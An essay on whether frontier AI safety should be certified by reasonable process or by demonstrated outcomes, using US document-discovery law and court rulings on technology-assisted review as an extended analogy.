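# Should frontier AI safety be certified by reasonable process or by demonstrated outcomes?

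## What does it mean to certify safety by process or by outcome?

A safety certification is a signed statement that a product, system or piece of work meets a standard. The responsible company or an outside body signs it. Aviation and the chemical industry rely on such statements. Governments and AI companies are now working out what a certification for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, should contain.

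A developer can certify that it took reasonable care to find and reduce a model's dangers, which is certification by process, or that the risk from the model is below a stated numerical level, which is certification by outcome. Either claim can be true while the other is false, because a diligent developer can overlook a danger and a careless one can release a model that happens to be harmless.

A process standard holds the responsible party to a promise of reasonable care. A court, regulator or auditor judges what that party did, including its methods, care, checks and records. An outcome standard holds the party to a promise about risk, so they judge the result, which may be a measured error rate, an estimated risk, or whether harm occurred.

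Both approaches have defenders in AI policy. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that no major framework for regulating AI quantifies acceptable risk or provides a way to verify it. They want a public authority to set a maximum probability of failure, and each system to be tested statistically against it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, prefer flexible rules about how firms manage AI, with close human oversight. Existing law leans towards process. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as a clear example of regulation by process and standards, and criticises it for covering both too much and too little.

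Some proposals combine process and outcomes. One is the safety case, in which a developer argues step by step from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) insists that this argument must ultimately be about outcomes, so a developer cannot just say that it tested the system with the best available techniques. Yet much of the evidence the paper would include consists of reports on how people identified risks, consulted experts and ran tests.

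### Rules about equipment, plans and results

Regulators of other hazardous industries have faced this choice for decades. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts those regulators' rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule applies while the firm is acting and specifies the equipment it must install or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule applies to the results and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them, but the firm decides most of what the plan says.

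Meat processing illustrates the difference. American inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture introduced a management-based rule called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant must identify what could contaminate its food at every stage, pick the points where it can control the danger, set a limit for each point, monitor those limits and keep records. A technology-based rule would instead have specified which equipment every plant had to buy, while a performance-based rule would have capped the bacteria in the finished meat. HACCP also has a small performance-based element, since a plant that ships contaminated food can be in violation however good its plan looked.

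Technology-based and management-based rules are process standards, and performance-based rules are outcome standards. A promise of reasonable care is closest to a management-based rule, because it lets the developer decide what care requires.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends largely on what the regulator can find out at a tolerable cost. Performance-based rules require an output that the regulator can measure, or a close proxy for it. Technology-based rules require similar firms with stable methods, or the mandated equipment will be wrong for many of them. The case for management-based rules is strongest where the output is hard to measure and the firms vary.

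Frontier AI looks like such a case because its worst possible harms are rare, its uses are open-ended and its methods change quickly. Coglianese and Crum therefore recommend management-based regulation for AI. But their recommendation relies on the premise that regulators cannot measure the output well, which Levy and Perl dispute.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that management-based rules can also fail, because a firm that does not share the regulator's goal may write a plan and do little with it. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they would use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan. The law did not require the firms to carry out the plans.

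Rules that require a process can be mistaken for rules that require an outcome. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 American report on hazardous industries, classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one component of a problem (the micro level) or the whole problem (the macro level). An order to run a particular filter on a chatbot's answers would be a micro-level means, and an order to maintain a company-wide system for managing risk would be a macro-level means. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that people sometimes mislabel rules of the company-wide kind as "performance-based". This mistake is easy to make with AI, where a commitment to "robust risk management" can sound like a commitment to a particular level of risk.

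The choice between process and outcome is separate from the choice between general principles and specific rules, which is the subject of *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on regulating frontier AI. A demand about outcomes can be general, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", or specific, such as a maximum yearly probability of disaster. A demand about process can also be general, such as "take reasonable care", or specific, such as an order to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

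### What counts as a demonstrated outcome

"Demonstrated outcome" can mean a measured test result, an estimate of future risk, or a record of harm or its absence. A model could do well on a safety test, have an estimated risk above the permitted level, and have harmed nobody so far.

A test result is the easiest of these to obtain, but it can differ greatly from the result people care about. Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests is a notorious example. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) reported that the cars appeared to emit up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. American regulators had a similar problem in the 1990s with makers of heavy diesel truck engines, who also had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test. With language models, test results can be misleading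 even when nobody cheats. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt that kept its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. A refusal rate measured on one set of wordings may therefore not hold for another.

An estimate of future risk comes closer to what the public wants to know, but that risk cannot be measured directly. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target for a frontier AI safety case: the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. A developer could support such a figure only by combining test results with assumptions about who will use the model, for what, and how well the safeguards will hold, so any weakness in those assumptions would weaken the estimate.

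Levy and Perl take aviation as proof that numerical targets can work for complex systems. A safety-critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. But they also note that DO-178, the standard for onboard software, mandates a fully traceable development lifecycle, which is a process requirement. Aviation thus sets a numerical target for the function and relies heavily on a controlled development process to make the software good enough to meet it.

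A record of harm has the advantage of consisting of real events. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has ever been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, which is impressive given how much aircraft using it have flown. A new AI model has no such history when its developer must decide whether to release it. Even after release, a clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Suppose a system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, a thousand times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example. It would still have a 99.99 percent chance of getting through its first year without one. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* makes the same point about safety rules in general, whose effect is inherently hard to assess when the failures they exist to prevent are catastrophic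 and rare.

### The comparison with document search

American lawyers have long signed statements of this sort, in a setting with lower stakes and much better records. Most large lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side must find and hand over relevant documents. A document is called responsive if it falls within the other side's valid requests. A big company has to search its own archive on its opponent's behalf, and that archive may hold millions of emails and files, only a small share of them responsive.

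Few firms would now read every document. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and software learns from those decisions to score the rest. The searching side then picks a cut-off and might, for instance, hand over every document that scores above 80 percent. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of all responsive documents that the search found. If 10,000 responsive documents exist and the search finds 7,000, recall is 70 percent.

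Lawyers know that document review always misses some relevant documents. Schieneman and Gricks (2013), in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, argue that technology-assisted review only makes this visible, because it lets lawyers estimate how many relevant documents they are leaving behind. They quote a judge in a case with more than three million emails, who wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify the result as complete, whatever the search method. The lawyer's signature instead certifies that the inquiry was reasonable.

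The other side has to take much of this on trust because it cannot look through the archive itself. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) explains that confidentiality and the legal protections for lawyers' communications and working papers also often stop it from probing how the search was done. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, a housing discrimination case, the plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its TAR software badly. The judge reviewed the process in private and disagreed, though the city still had to disclose more about its training method. Guha and colleagues add that courts rarely punish lawyers for discovery failures, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether they complied.

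An AI developer is in a similar position to the searching side. It holds the model, the test results and the usage logs, and it must assure people who cannot see most of this that it has missed little of importance. But a company's archive is finite and already exists, so anyone with access can draw a random sample from it. An AI model's future failures cannot be sampled this way because they depend on users and requests that have yet to appear. If certifying an outcome is difficult for the archive, it will be at least as difficult for the model.

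### Four searches

An invented case shows how the two kinds of standard differ. A customer sues a pump manufacturer over a faulty part. The manufacturer holds a million documents, of which 10,000 are responsive, although nobody involved knows that figure. A process standard would require the manufacturer to conduct a reasonable search, while an outcome standard would require it to find at least, say, 75 percent of the responsive documents.

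One team of lawyers does everything a judge could ask. They interview engineers, train the software on several thousand documents, check a random sample of what it set aside, and keep notes throughout. They find 4,000 of the 10,000 relevant documents. The original designers, who have since left, had a nickname for the faulty part that nobody mentioned in the interviews. The reviewers who check the sample don't know the nickname either, so they mark the documents that use it as irrelevant, and the check finds no missed documents.

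The manufacturer could instead have hired a firm where an assistant types the pump's model number into a search box and hands over whatever comes up, without tests or notes. This search would have found 8,500 documents, because the staff happened to put the model number in the subject line of nearly every email about the pump.

The other two combinations need no story.

| | Finds 85% (misses 1,500) | Finds 40% (misses 6,000) |
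|---|---|---|
| **Careful search** | Passes both standards | Passes the process standard, fails the outcome standard |
| **Careless search** | Fails the process standard, passes the outcome standard | Fails both standards |

For the customer, who needs the documents, the process standard gets the two cases where process and outcome disagree backwards, because it passes the search that missed 6,000 documents and fails the one that missed 1,500. The outcome standard corrects this, but it does so by passing the assistant's search, which succeeded by luck. The same method could easily fail in the next lawsuit, at a company with different email habits.

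An outcome certificate also depends on a process, because a lawyer signing one has only an estimate of recall, which has to come from measurement. The assistant's search meets the outcome standard, but nobody at that firm could honestly certify that it does, because nobody measured anything. The careful team could have certified high recall in good faith, based on its clean sample, and the certificate would have been false. A blind spot shared by the searchers and the checkers can spoil both the search and the measurement.

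In a lawsuit these errors are usually bearable, because a judge can order a second search and the law requires effort in proportion to the stakes. Recall also counts every missed document equally, whether it is a lunch invitation or the memo that would have decided the case. That simplification is tolerable for a pump but much less so for a frontier model, where evaluators might fail to look for an ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A second search would come too late once people had died. Is reasonable care enough to certify when an honest miss could kill thousands of people? If not, can anyone measure the outcome well enough to certify that instead?

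## What must a lawyer certify about a document search?

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in the federal trial courts, requires American lawyers to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry.

### What the signature covers

Rule 26(g) applies to both requests for documents and responses. At least one of the party's lawyers must sign each one personally, and a party without a lawyer must sign for itself. According to the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, the other side may ignore an unsigned response, and the court must strike it unless the lawyer promptly signs it.

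A lawyer who signs a response certifies that it is consistent with the rules and has a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer also certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that it is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome given what is at stake. The lawyer certifies all of this only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry".

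Nothing on that list mentions completeness. The duty to search comes from its reference to the rules, which oblige a party to hand over what the other side has validly requested. The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition* (2018) quotes a 1983 committee note on this point, under which the lawyer certifies only a reasonable effort to make sure that the client has provided all the responsive information.

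The test is objective. A judge compares the inquiry with what a reasonable lawyer would have done in the circumstances, so an honest belief that the effort was good enough is not sufficient. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "reasonable inquiry" the same way in Rule 11, which covers complaints and other court filings. A publisher had accused a rival of copying its directory, claiming that ten of the rival's listings contained errors the publisher had planted. A law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses and learned that nine of the ten listings were correct.

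Under the objective test, a lawyer cannot simply forward a document request to the client and sign whatever comes back. In *Venator v. Interstate Res., Inc.* (2016), a federal court in Georgia found two breaches of Rule 26(g) where the lawyers had left the search to the client's human resources manager without proper supervision or follow-up.

If a lawyer breaches the rule "without substantial justification", the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both, even if the other side has not asked for it. The judge chooses an appropriate sanction, which may be an order to pay the legal fees that the breach caused. However, Guha and colleagues report that courts rarely punish discovery failures.

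Rule 26(e) imposes a separate duty that continues after the signature. A party that learns its response was incomplete in some material respect must correct it in good time, unless the other side already has the missing information. The duty concerns the result, so it applies however careful the original search was, but it begins only when the party learns of the gap.

### Where "complete and correct" applies

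Early in most lawsuits, before anyone has requested anything, each side must disclose the witnesses and documents it may use to support its case, a calculation of any damages it claims, and any insurance that might pay the judgment. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs these initial disclosures certifies that they are "complete and correct" at that time.

The scope of those words came up in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the case with more than three million emails. It was apparently the first in which a court approved technology-assisted review. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination. Both sides accepted that MSL could use the software but disagreed about how. Judge Andrew Peck approved MSL's plan, and the women objected that he had given MSL's lawyers unlawful "cover". They argued that Rule 26(g) required the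 lawyers to certify that their document production was complete and correct.

Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, answered that the plaintiffs had misread the rule. "Disclosure" is a technical term for material that a party must volunteer. Responses to document requests fall under a different paragraph, which leaves out the word "complete" and includes a proportionality standard. He justified the difference by explaining that initial disclosures cover what a party may use for its own side, and that a party that leaves something out almost automatically loses the right to use it. A lawyer decides what goes on that list and so can reasonably promise that it is complete, but has no such control over an archive that other people wrote.

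Not every court distinguishes between the two paragraphs. EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes a ruling that applied the "complete and correct" standard to an ordinary discovery response. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's text, but its effect is limited because the qualification about belief and reasonable inquiry precedes both paragraphs. Even a lawyer who signs initial disclosures certifies only a belief, formed after reasonable inquiry, that they are complete. The breach in the case EDRM describes was a failure of process, since the lawyers had let their clients run the searches with little oversight.

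The women in *Da Silva Moore* also asked, in effect, for an outcome standard. MSL planned to check a random sample of the documents that the software had marked as irrelevant, and the women complained that the plan did not specify how many relevant ones the sample could contain before the search failed. Peck thought it was too early to set a number. He first wanted to know how many relevant documents the search would find, what it would cost, and what kind of documents it had missed. MSL might have to retrain the software if the sample contained a single "smoking gun", but might not if it contained several relevant documents that added nothing to the case.

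### How much searching is enough

The amount of effort that counts as reasonable depends on proportionality. Rule 26(b)(1) entitles a party to relevant material, other than privileged material, only if it is proportional to the needs of the case. It lists six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the relevant information
- each side's resources
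- the importance of the requested material in resolving the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

These factors can conflict. In the invented pump case, the manufacturer holds nearly all the documents, which favours a wide search. But a $200,000 search would be hard to justify if the customer lost only $50,000. If the pump had failed in a hospital and a patient had died, the same search might well be proportionate.

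Peck applied an older version of the rule, which listed most of these factors in a separate paragraph about when a judge must limit discovery. Amendments in 2015 moved them into the definition of what a party may obtain. Under the amended rule, if only a disproportionate search would find a document, the other side is not entitled to that search, and a lawyer who does not run it has not violated the certification.

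Proportionality does not allow a party to pick a budget and stop searching when the money runs out. MSL first proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 documents that the software scored highest, at a cost of about $5 each. Peck refused because nobody yet knew how many important documents ranked below those 40,000, and proportionality "requires consideration of results as well as costs". A process standard can therefore include evidence about outcomes. A judge can consider what a search found and missed when deciding whether it was reasonable to stop there, but the rules set no level of recall that decides the question.

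### Who chooses the method

A process standard could prescribe the process in detail, as technology-based rules do for factory equipment, but American discovery law mostly lets the party that has to search choose its own process. Principle 6 of the *Sedona Principles*, the best-known statement of this idea, holds that the producing party is best placed to evaluate the methods for its own electronic documents. The principles are published by the Sedona Conference, a non-profit institute that brings together judges, lawyers and technical experts. They are not law, but courts often cite them.

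The Sedona Conference defends Principle 6 mainly on grounds of knowledge and cost. Companies store information in very different ways, and an outsider rarely knows enough about a company's systems and staff to design a good search. The producing party also usually pays for the search and faces sanctions if it goes wrong. The Conference therefore opposes court orders that fix the method in advance, and compares them to restraints on speech before publication. Peck, an early supporter of review software, followed the principle in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), where he declined to make the city use such software even though he thought it was the better tool.

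The guide also restricts "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched. It would allow these only if the parties agree or if there is specific, tangible evidence that the producing party materially failed in its duties. Under Principle 7, a requesting party that asks a court to order more searching must prove that the earlier steps were inadequate. Together the two principles give the producing party considerable protection, and they favour whichever side holds more documents.

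### What a lawyer should be able to show

A party that chooses its own search method may later have to defend it. The Sedona Conference tried to set out how in its *Commentary on Defense of Process* (2016), a draft published for public comment. It now marks the draft as out of date and no longer its consensus view, so the draft is useful as a record of what specialists proposed in 2016 but not as current guidance.

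The draft's thirteen principles begin with the standard for a search, which should be reasonable and proportionate but need not be perfect or even the best available. The producing party chooses the method after proper investigation, with help from people who know the subject and the technology. It may use search terms and other filters, and nobody has to read every document. Software-assisted review should meet the same standard as any other method, and a party may use software to identify privileged documents.

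Much of the investigation consists of routine questions. Suppose the client's IT representative reports that she has collected all the relevant employees' email from the company's server. The lawyer may still need to ask whether those employees also save email on their own computers or on portable drives. Far less investigation is enough in a small case. In the draft's example, a $50,000 dispute over defective goods, the supplier's general counsel and one account representative search their own email after discussing the method with outside lawyers. A court could find that reasonable because a wider search would be expensive and would probably add little of importance.

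The draft also calls for reasonable validation, since even a well-planned search can go wrong in unforeseen ways. For example, a filter that excludes everything created before January 2010 might also remove an older report attached to a 2011 email. A large case may require random sampling, while a small one may need no separate check.

On record-keeping, the draft recommends that a party write down its key decisions at or near the time it makes them, starting as early as possible, for example when the duty to preserve documents first arises. Recording every decision would be impractical. The records worth keeping include:

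- the instructions to staff not to delete relevant material, and who received them
- interviews with key employees about where they keep documents
- the sources the party considered, including those it left out and why
- the search terms, date limits and software settings
- the instructions given to reviewers
- the sampling or other checks on the results
- any agreements with the other side

In one of the draft's examples, an employee keeps his files on flash drives in a locked desk drawer, and three teams at the same company use three different systems for shared documents. Two years later, nobody is likely to remember how the lawyers handled each of these sources.

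The remaining principles encourage the two sides to exchange information about their methods early and to settle disagreements informally. A court should order discovery about the search only for good cause. It should not rule on whether the search was adequate until it has enough facts, which often means waiting until the party doing the search has handed over most of the documents.

### Freedom of information and privileged documents

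American courts apply similar reasoning to searches for government records. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records from federal agencies and sue if they believe an agency has not searched properly. The writer Harold Weisberg sued for records about the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. In *Weisberg v. Department of Justice* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the issue was whether the search had been adequate, not whether other responsive documents might exist.

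The same court repeated in *Iturralde v. Comptroller of the Currency* (2003) that courts generally judge a search by whether its methods were appropriate, not by what it found. A document may be missing because the agency accidentally lost or destroyed it, or because a thorough search missed it. But the court said a missing document can count heavily against an agency that ignored clear signs of where to look, because the absence is then evidence of a bad method.

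Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) deals with the opposite mistake, handing over too much. Parties may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential requests for legal advice, but in a very large production they are likely to hand some over by accident. Courts used to disagree about whether this gave up the privilege. Some held that any disclosure did, however careful the party had been. Others held that only a deliberate disclosure did, and many looked at how much care the party had taken.

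Rule 502(b), which Congress enacted in 2008, adopted the test based on care. A party that discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps its privilege if the disclosure was accidental, it had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and it promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error. Those corrective steps can include a notice under Rule 26(b)(5)(B), after which the other side must return, set aside or destroy the document and may not use it until the court has resolved the privilege claim. The law thus excuses a screening that clearly failed, provided the process was sound and the party acted quickly to limit the damage.

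### The case for judging the process

The most common argument for these rules is that perfection is impossible. Peck cites research in which human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70 to 75 percent of the time, so even a team that read every email would make many mistakes. Almost every lawyer in a large case would breach a rule that demanded every responsive document. This is a good argument against requiring 100 percent recall, but not against a lower target such as 75 percent.

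Cost is a better argument against any fixed target. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* exist to make lawsuits just, speedy and inexpensive. Reaching 75 percent might be cheap in one archive but ruinously expensive in another. Proportionality lets a judge consider both that cost and the importance of whatever is missing.

The requesting party can also object while there is still time to change the search. The rules require both sides to confer early about electronic documents, and either can take a dispute to the judge. In *Da Silva Moore*, the women supplied their own keywords, which led MSL's lawyers to review another 4,000 documents to train the software. MSL also agreed to show the women every non-privileged document it used for training, including the irrelevant ones. A party with this much influence over the search has weaker grounds to complain about the method afterwards.

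Hindsight is a further reason for caution, because the search term that would have found a missing document looks obvious once the document surfaces. In the pump case, anyone who has seen the engineers' nickname for the faulty part will wonder why the lawyers never searched for it. Under the 1983 committee note on Rule 11, judges should avoid the wisdom of hindsight and consider what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer signed. This makes sense for searches too, since otherwise a lawyer's duty would depend on facts discovered later.

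### The side that cannot see

The main objection is that the requesting party cannot see what is missing. It must offer specific evidence of a failure before it can learn how the other side searched, but much of that evidence is in the other side's files. The producing party may not know about the failure either. Peck describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents but had found only 20 percent on average.

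Courts answer that other evidence often reveals missing documents. An email may refer to an attachment that was never handed over, a witness may mention a report under questioning, or another company may hold a copy of a letter. A former employee may know which systems the company used. Such evidence can justify an order for more information or a new search, but mere suspicion that more documents exist usually cannot. Courts also rely on the lawyer's signature, which exposes the lawyer to sanctions, and on the duty to correct a response later.

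This answer works well for documents that someone outside the company has reason to expect, but it does little for a document that nobody outside has heard of, which may be the one that matters most. Some judges have therefore required parties to disclose their search terms and the sources they searched. The 2016 Sedona draft quotes the judge in *Ruiz-Bueno v. Scott*, who observed that neither the lawyers nor the court can discuss a search's adequacy intelligently without shared information about it.

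Freedom-of-information law requires the agency to explain its search, because the agency can see the archive and the requester cannot. Before a court will accept the search, the agency must describe it in a reasonably detailed sworn statement, including the search terms and the files covered. The court presumes that the statement is made in good faith, but a vague one is not enough. The standard is still reasonable process, but the agency must provide this explanation before the requester has proved anything. Regulators who adopt a process standard for AI developers could impose the same burden.

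## What have courts done when a reasonable search missed documents?

American judges have usually accepted a search that missed documents if the party that ran it used a reasonable method. They have been harsher when that party had to justify its search and could not, or when the omissions seemed too convenient to be accidental. Most of these rulings come from trial judges resolving a dispute in a single lawsuit, so they don't bind other courts, though later judges often cite them.

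### A search too expensive to repeat

Hundreds of plaintiffs sued Biomet over a hip implant it made, and their cases went to one federal judge, Robert Miller of the Northern District of Indiana. His 2013 order in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* concerned a collection of 19.5 million documents. Biomet first ran keyword searches, which cut the collection to 3.9 million, and then removed duplicates, which left 2.5 million. It used technology-assisted review (TAR) only after these steps, and eight contract lawyers reviewed a sample to train the software.

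The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the keyword search had tainted everything that followed, because TAR cannot find a document that the keywords have already excluded. They cited studies in which such searches found less than a quarter of the relevant documents. They wanted Biomet to go back and run TAR on all 19.5 million documents, with both sides training the software together. Biomet objected that this would cost it millions more. It had already spent about $1.07 million and expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total.

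Biomet had also tested a random sample of the documents that its keyword search excluded. It estimated, with 99 percent confidence, that between 0.55 and 1.33 percent of the excluded documents were responsive.

Miller ruled that Biomet had fully met its obligations. He had to decide only whether Biomet had done enough, not whether using TAR from the start would have worked better. He accepted that starting again might well turn up more relevant documents, but he inferred from the sample that there would be comparatively few, and finding them would cost Biomet a million dollars or more. Even with so many plaintiffs and so much money at stake, he could not find that the likely benefit matched the expense. If the plaintiffs wanted the remaining documents, they could pay for the search.

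Biomet's figures imply that the keyword search missed between 86,000 and 207,000 responsive documents, because the rate of about 1 percent applies to some 15.6 million documents. The company also estimated that 1.37 to 2.47 percent of the whole collection was responsive, or between 267,000 and 482,000 documents. If the true numbers were at the midpoints of both ranges, the keyword search missed about 39 percent of the responsive documents, so recall was about 61 percent before counting any that the software missed later. The ranges are wide, so actual recall could be much higher or lower.

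Miller's order does not include this calculation. He noted instead that Biomet's keywords had picked out 16 percent of the collection, far more than the share that was responsive. This shows that the keywords retrieved plenty of documents, but not that they retrieved the right ones. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) criticised the court for accepting measurements of precision, the share of retrieved documents that are responsive, instead of recall.

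The plaintiffs relied on general research and on a claim that TAR finds 75 to 95 percent of the relevant documents. Miller traced the 75 percent figure to a legal newspaper, which had not vouched for it, and could find no source for the 95 percent figure. Nothing in his order suggests that the plaintiffs argued from Biomet's own sample, which was better evidence for their side than anything they cited.

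Four months later Miller also declined to make Biomet identify the documents it had used to train the software, according to eDiscovery Law's *Court Declines to Compel Identification of Seed Set, Encourages Cooperation* (2013). But he criticised the company's "unexplained lack of cooperation" and urged it to reconsider.

Judge Denise Cote was similarly forgiving in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. HSBC* (2014), part of a group of huge lawsuits over mortgage securities. She wrote that in document production on that scale, the parties could expect a diligent, good-faith effort to produce what the agreed methods uncovered, but not perfection. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.* (2015), Judge Peck listed her ruling among those that had approved a party's use of TAR.

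### A search that fell short of its target

In *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner*, a U.S. Tax Court case, the two sides had a recall target. The IRS Commissioner believed that certain transfers between related companies were disguised gifts, while the taxpayers called them loans. He wanted the contents of two backup tapes, and the taxpayers proposed to search them with TAR. In 2014 Judge Ronald Buch allowed this over the Commissioner's objection that the technology was unproven, but said the Commissioner could return to court if he thought the response was incomplete.

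The two sides then worked together closely. CloudNine's *Cooperation in Predictive Coding Exercise Fails to Avoid Disputed Production* describes how the taxpayers ran the Commissioner's 76 search terms, which returned about 406,000 documents. The Commissioner labelled two random samples of 1,000 documents each. The software performed badly, so he labelled about 1,000 more that it had ranked as likely relevant. The taxpayers' technicians offered him another sample but told him it would probably not improve the model, and he declined.

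He then had to choose how much to ask for. A lower cut-off score finds more of the responsive documents but buries them among more irrelevant ones. *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016) reproduces the taxpayers' projections, which included these:

| Recall target | Documents returned | Responsive documents among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52,336 | 8,712 | 16% |
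| 75% | 69,781 | 9,801 | 14% |
| 85% | 139,563 | 11,253 | 8% |
| 95% | 174,091 | 12,705 | 7% |

The Commissioner chose 95 percent. He received about 180,000 documents, kept 5,796 as responsive and returned the rest.

That was less than half the number projected. *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* argues that sampling error could not explain such a large difference and that true recall was probably well below 95 percent. But it also suggests that the Commissioner's staff may have labelled borderline documents as responsive during training, then applied a stricter test once they had the real documents. In that case, the search may have missed fewer documents than it appears.

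The Commissioner based his complaint to the court on different evidence. He ran a set of search terms and found 1,645 documents containing them, 1,353 of which the taxpayers had not handed over. He said these were highly likely to be relevant. The taxpayers counted only 1,360 documents containing the terms, said they had already produced 440 of them, and pointed out that many of the others fell outside the relevant dates.

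Buch did not decide whose count was right. He assumed that the response was flawed because recall was too low, but still refused to order more searching, according to eDiscovery Law's *Use of Predictive Coding was “Reasonable Inquiry,” Motion to Compel Additional Discovery* (2016). He thought the Commissioner was relying on two myths, that human review is the gold standard and that a response must be perfect, when the rules require only a reasonable inquiry.

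Neither point fully answers the Commissioner, who had asked for 95 percent, not perfection. Buch in effect treated that figure as a software setting. Once the taxpayers had handed over whatever the algorithm selected at that setting, their response was complete, even if it contained less than 95 percent of the responsive documents. This is hard to reconcile with the reason courts took an interest in such figures. Bauer (2018) explains that judges worried about the "black box" of TAR and used recall and precision to help decide whether a process had worked, and so whether it was reasonable.

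The Commissioner's own part in the search gave Buch a better reason for his ruling. The Commissioner had picked the target, and his staff had decided which training documents were relevant. *Dynamo* therefore offers weaker support to someone who designs a search alone and then misses a target.

### What persuades a judge to look again

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Biomet*, those in *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) had documents that the other side had plainly mislabelled. Three Black New Yorkers were challenging a policy that reserved half the flats in certain affordable housing lotteries for people who already lived in the district. The City had reviewed about 100,000 documents, at first by hand and then with TAR. Because of a technical error, the plaintiffs could read the text of five documents that the City had marked as non-responsive. All five looked responsive, and at least two had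 been used to train the software.

The plaintiffs argued that the City's reviewers had trained the software on too narrow an idea of relevance. Judge Katharine Parker had the City describe its training methods to her in private. She learned that the City had trained the software on more than 7,200 documents over five full rounds, briefed its reviewers on the issues in the case, and checked the results at the end. She also examined 15 documents that the City had first withheld as privileged and later relabelled as non-responsive. Nearly all were responsive, though most were only marginally relevant.

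Parker concluded that 20 questionable labels out of 100,000 documents did not cast doubt on the process as a whole. That comparison is too favorable to the City, because the plaintiffs had not checked all 100,000 documents. They had seen five of the labels by accident, and the other 15 came from a sample of 80 that Parker had ordered for a separate dispute about privilege. Nobody could tell from these 20 how many mistakes the remaining documents contained. A better argument for the City, which Parker also made, is that a few bad labels would have had little effect on software trained on more than 7,000 examples.

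She seems to have recognised the difficulty, because she ordered the City to hand over the 20 documents and two random samples of documents it had marked as non-responsive, 300 from one group of employees and 100 from another. If the samples revealed gaps, the two sides were to discuss whether more training and review were needed. The City also had to widen its search of some officials' files, because it had read an earlier order too narrowly.

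Guha and colleagues describe the ruling as requiring further details about the training, but only the judge received those details. The plaintiffs received a way to test the results, but Parker refused to give them the City's private submissions, which she regarded as protected legal work, or the cut-off score the City had used.

Under Parker's standard, a party that wants to question the other side's review process must show good cause, such as gross negligence, a failure to produce specific documents that exist or probably exist, or other misconduct. She found that the plaintiffs had not shown gross negligence, but she granted them the samples because of five mislabelled documents and the software's low rate of responsive documents. So a party needs to show less to see discarded documents than to have the search redone. In *Biomet*, a general claim that better methods exist was not enough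 for either. The list of keyword hits in *Dynamo* was not enough either, since it showed that certain words appeared in the missing documents but not that the documents mattered.

### Who has to explain the search

Two years later Parker decided another dispute about late documents, *Brown v. Barnes and Noble, Inc* (2019). The bookseller's café managers claimed it had wrongly denied them overtime pay. In 2017 they asked for documents about how the company had classified their jobs, and received a 2005 study of the role and some papers about a 2016 policy change. But the company did not formally search the email of its head of human resources or its top lawyer until the two sides had agreed on a search protocol, which took six months. The managers learned of important emails only when the company listed them as privileged in September 2019, days before discovery closed.

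The managers argued that the company could easily have asked two known witnesses to look through their inboxes. Parker held that the company's search had been reasonable throughout. Forwarding emails one by one can alter the technical data attached to them, and searching the accounts twice would have wasted money. The managers had also known about the delay and had not protested. Parker refused to strip the company of its privilege as a penalty for producing the list late, and said the proper remedy was to give the managers extra time to investigate if they needed it. She ordered the company to hand over the listed material about café managers, but that part of the ruling was about whether the material was privileged. The company later asked her to reconsider some of that part.

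Parker acknowledged that it was unclear how Barnes & Noble had carried out its earlier search, but she saw no reason to doubt the company's statement that it had not found the emails sooner.

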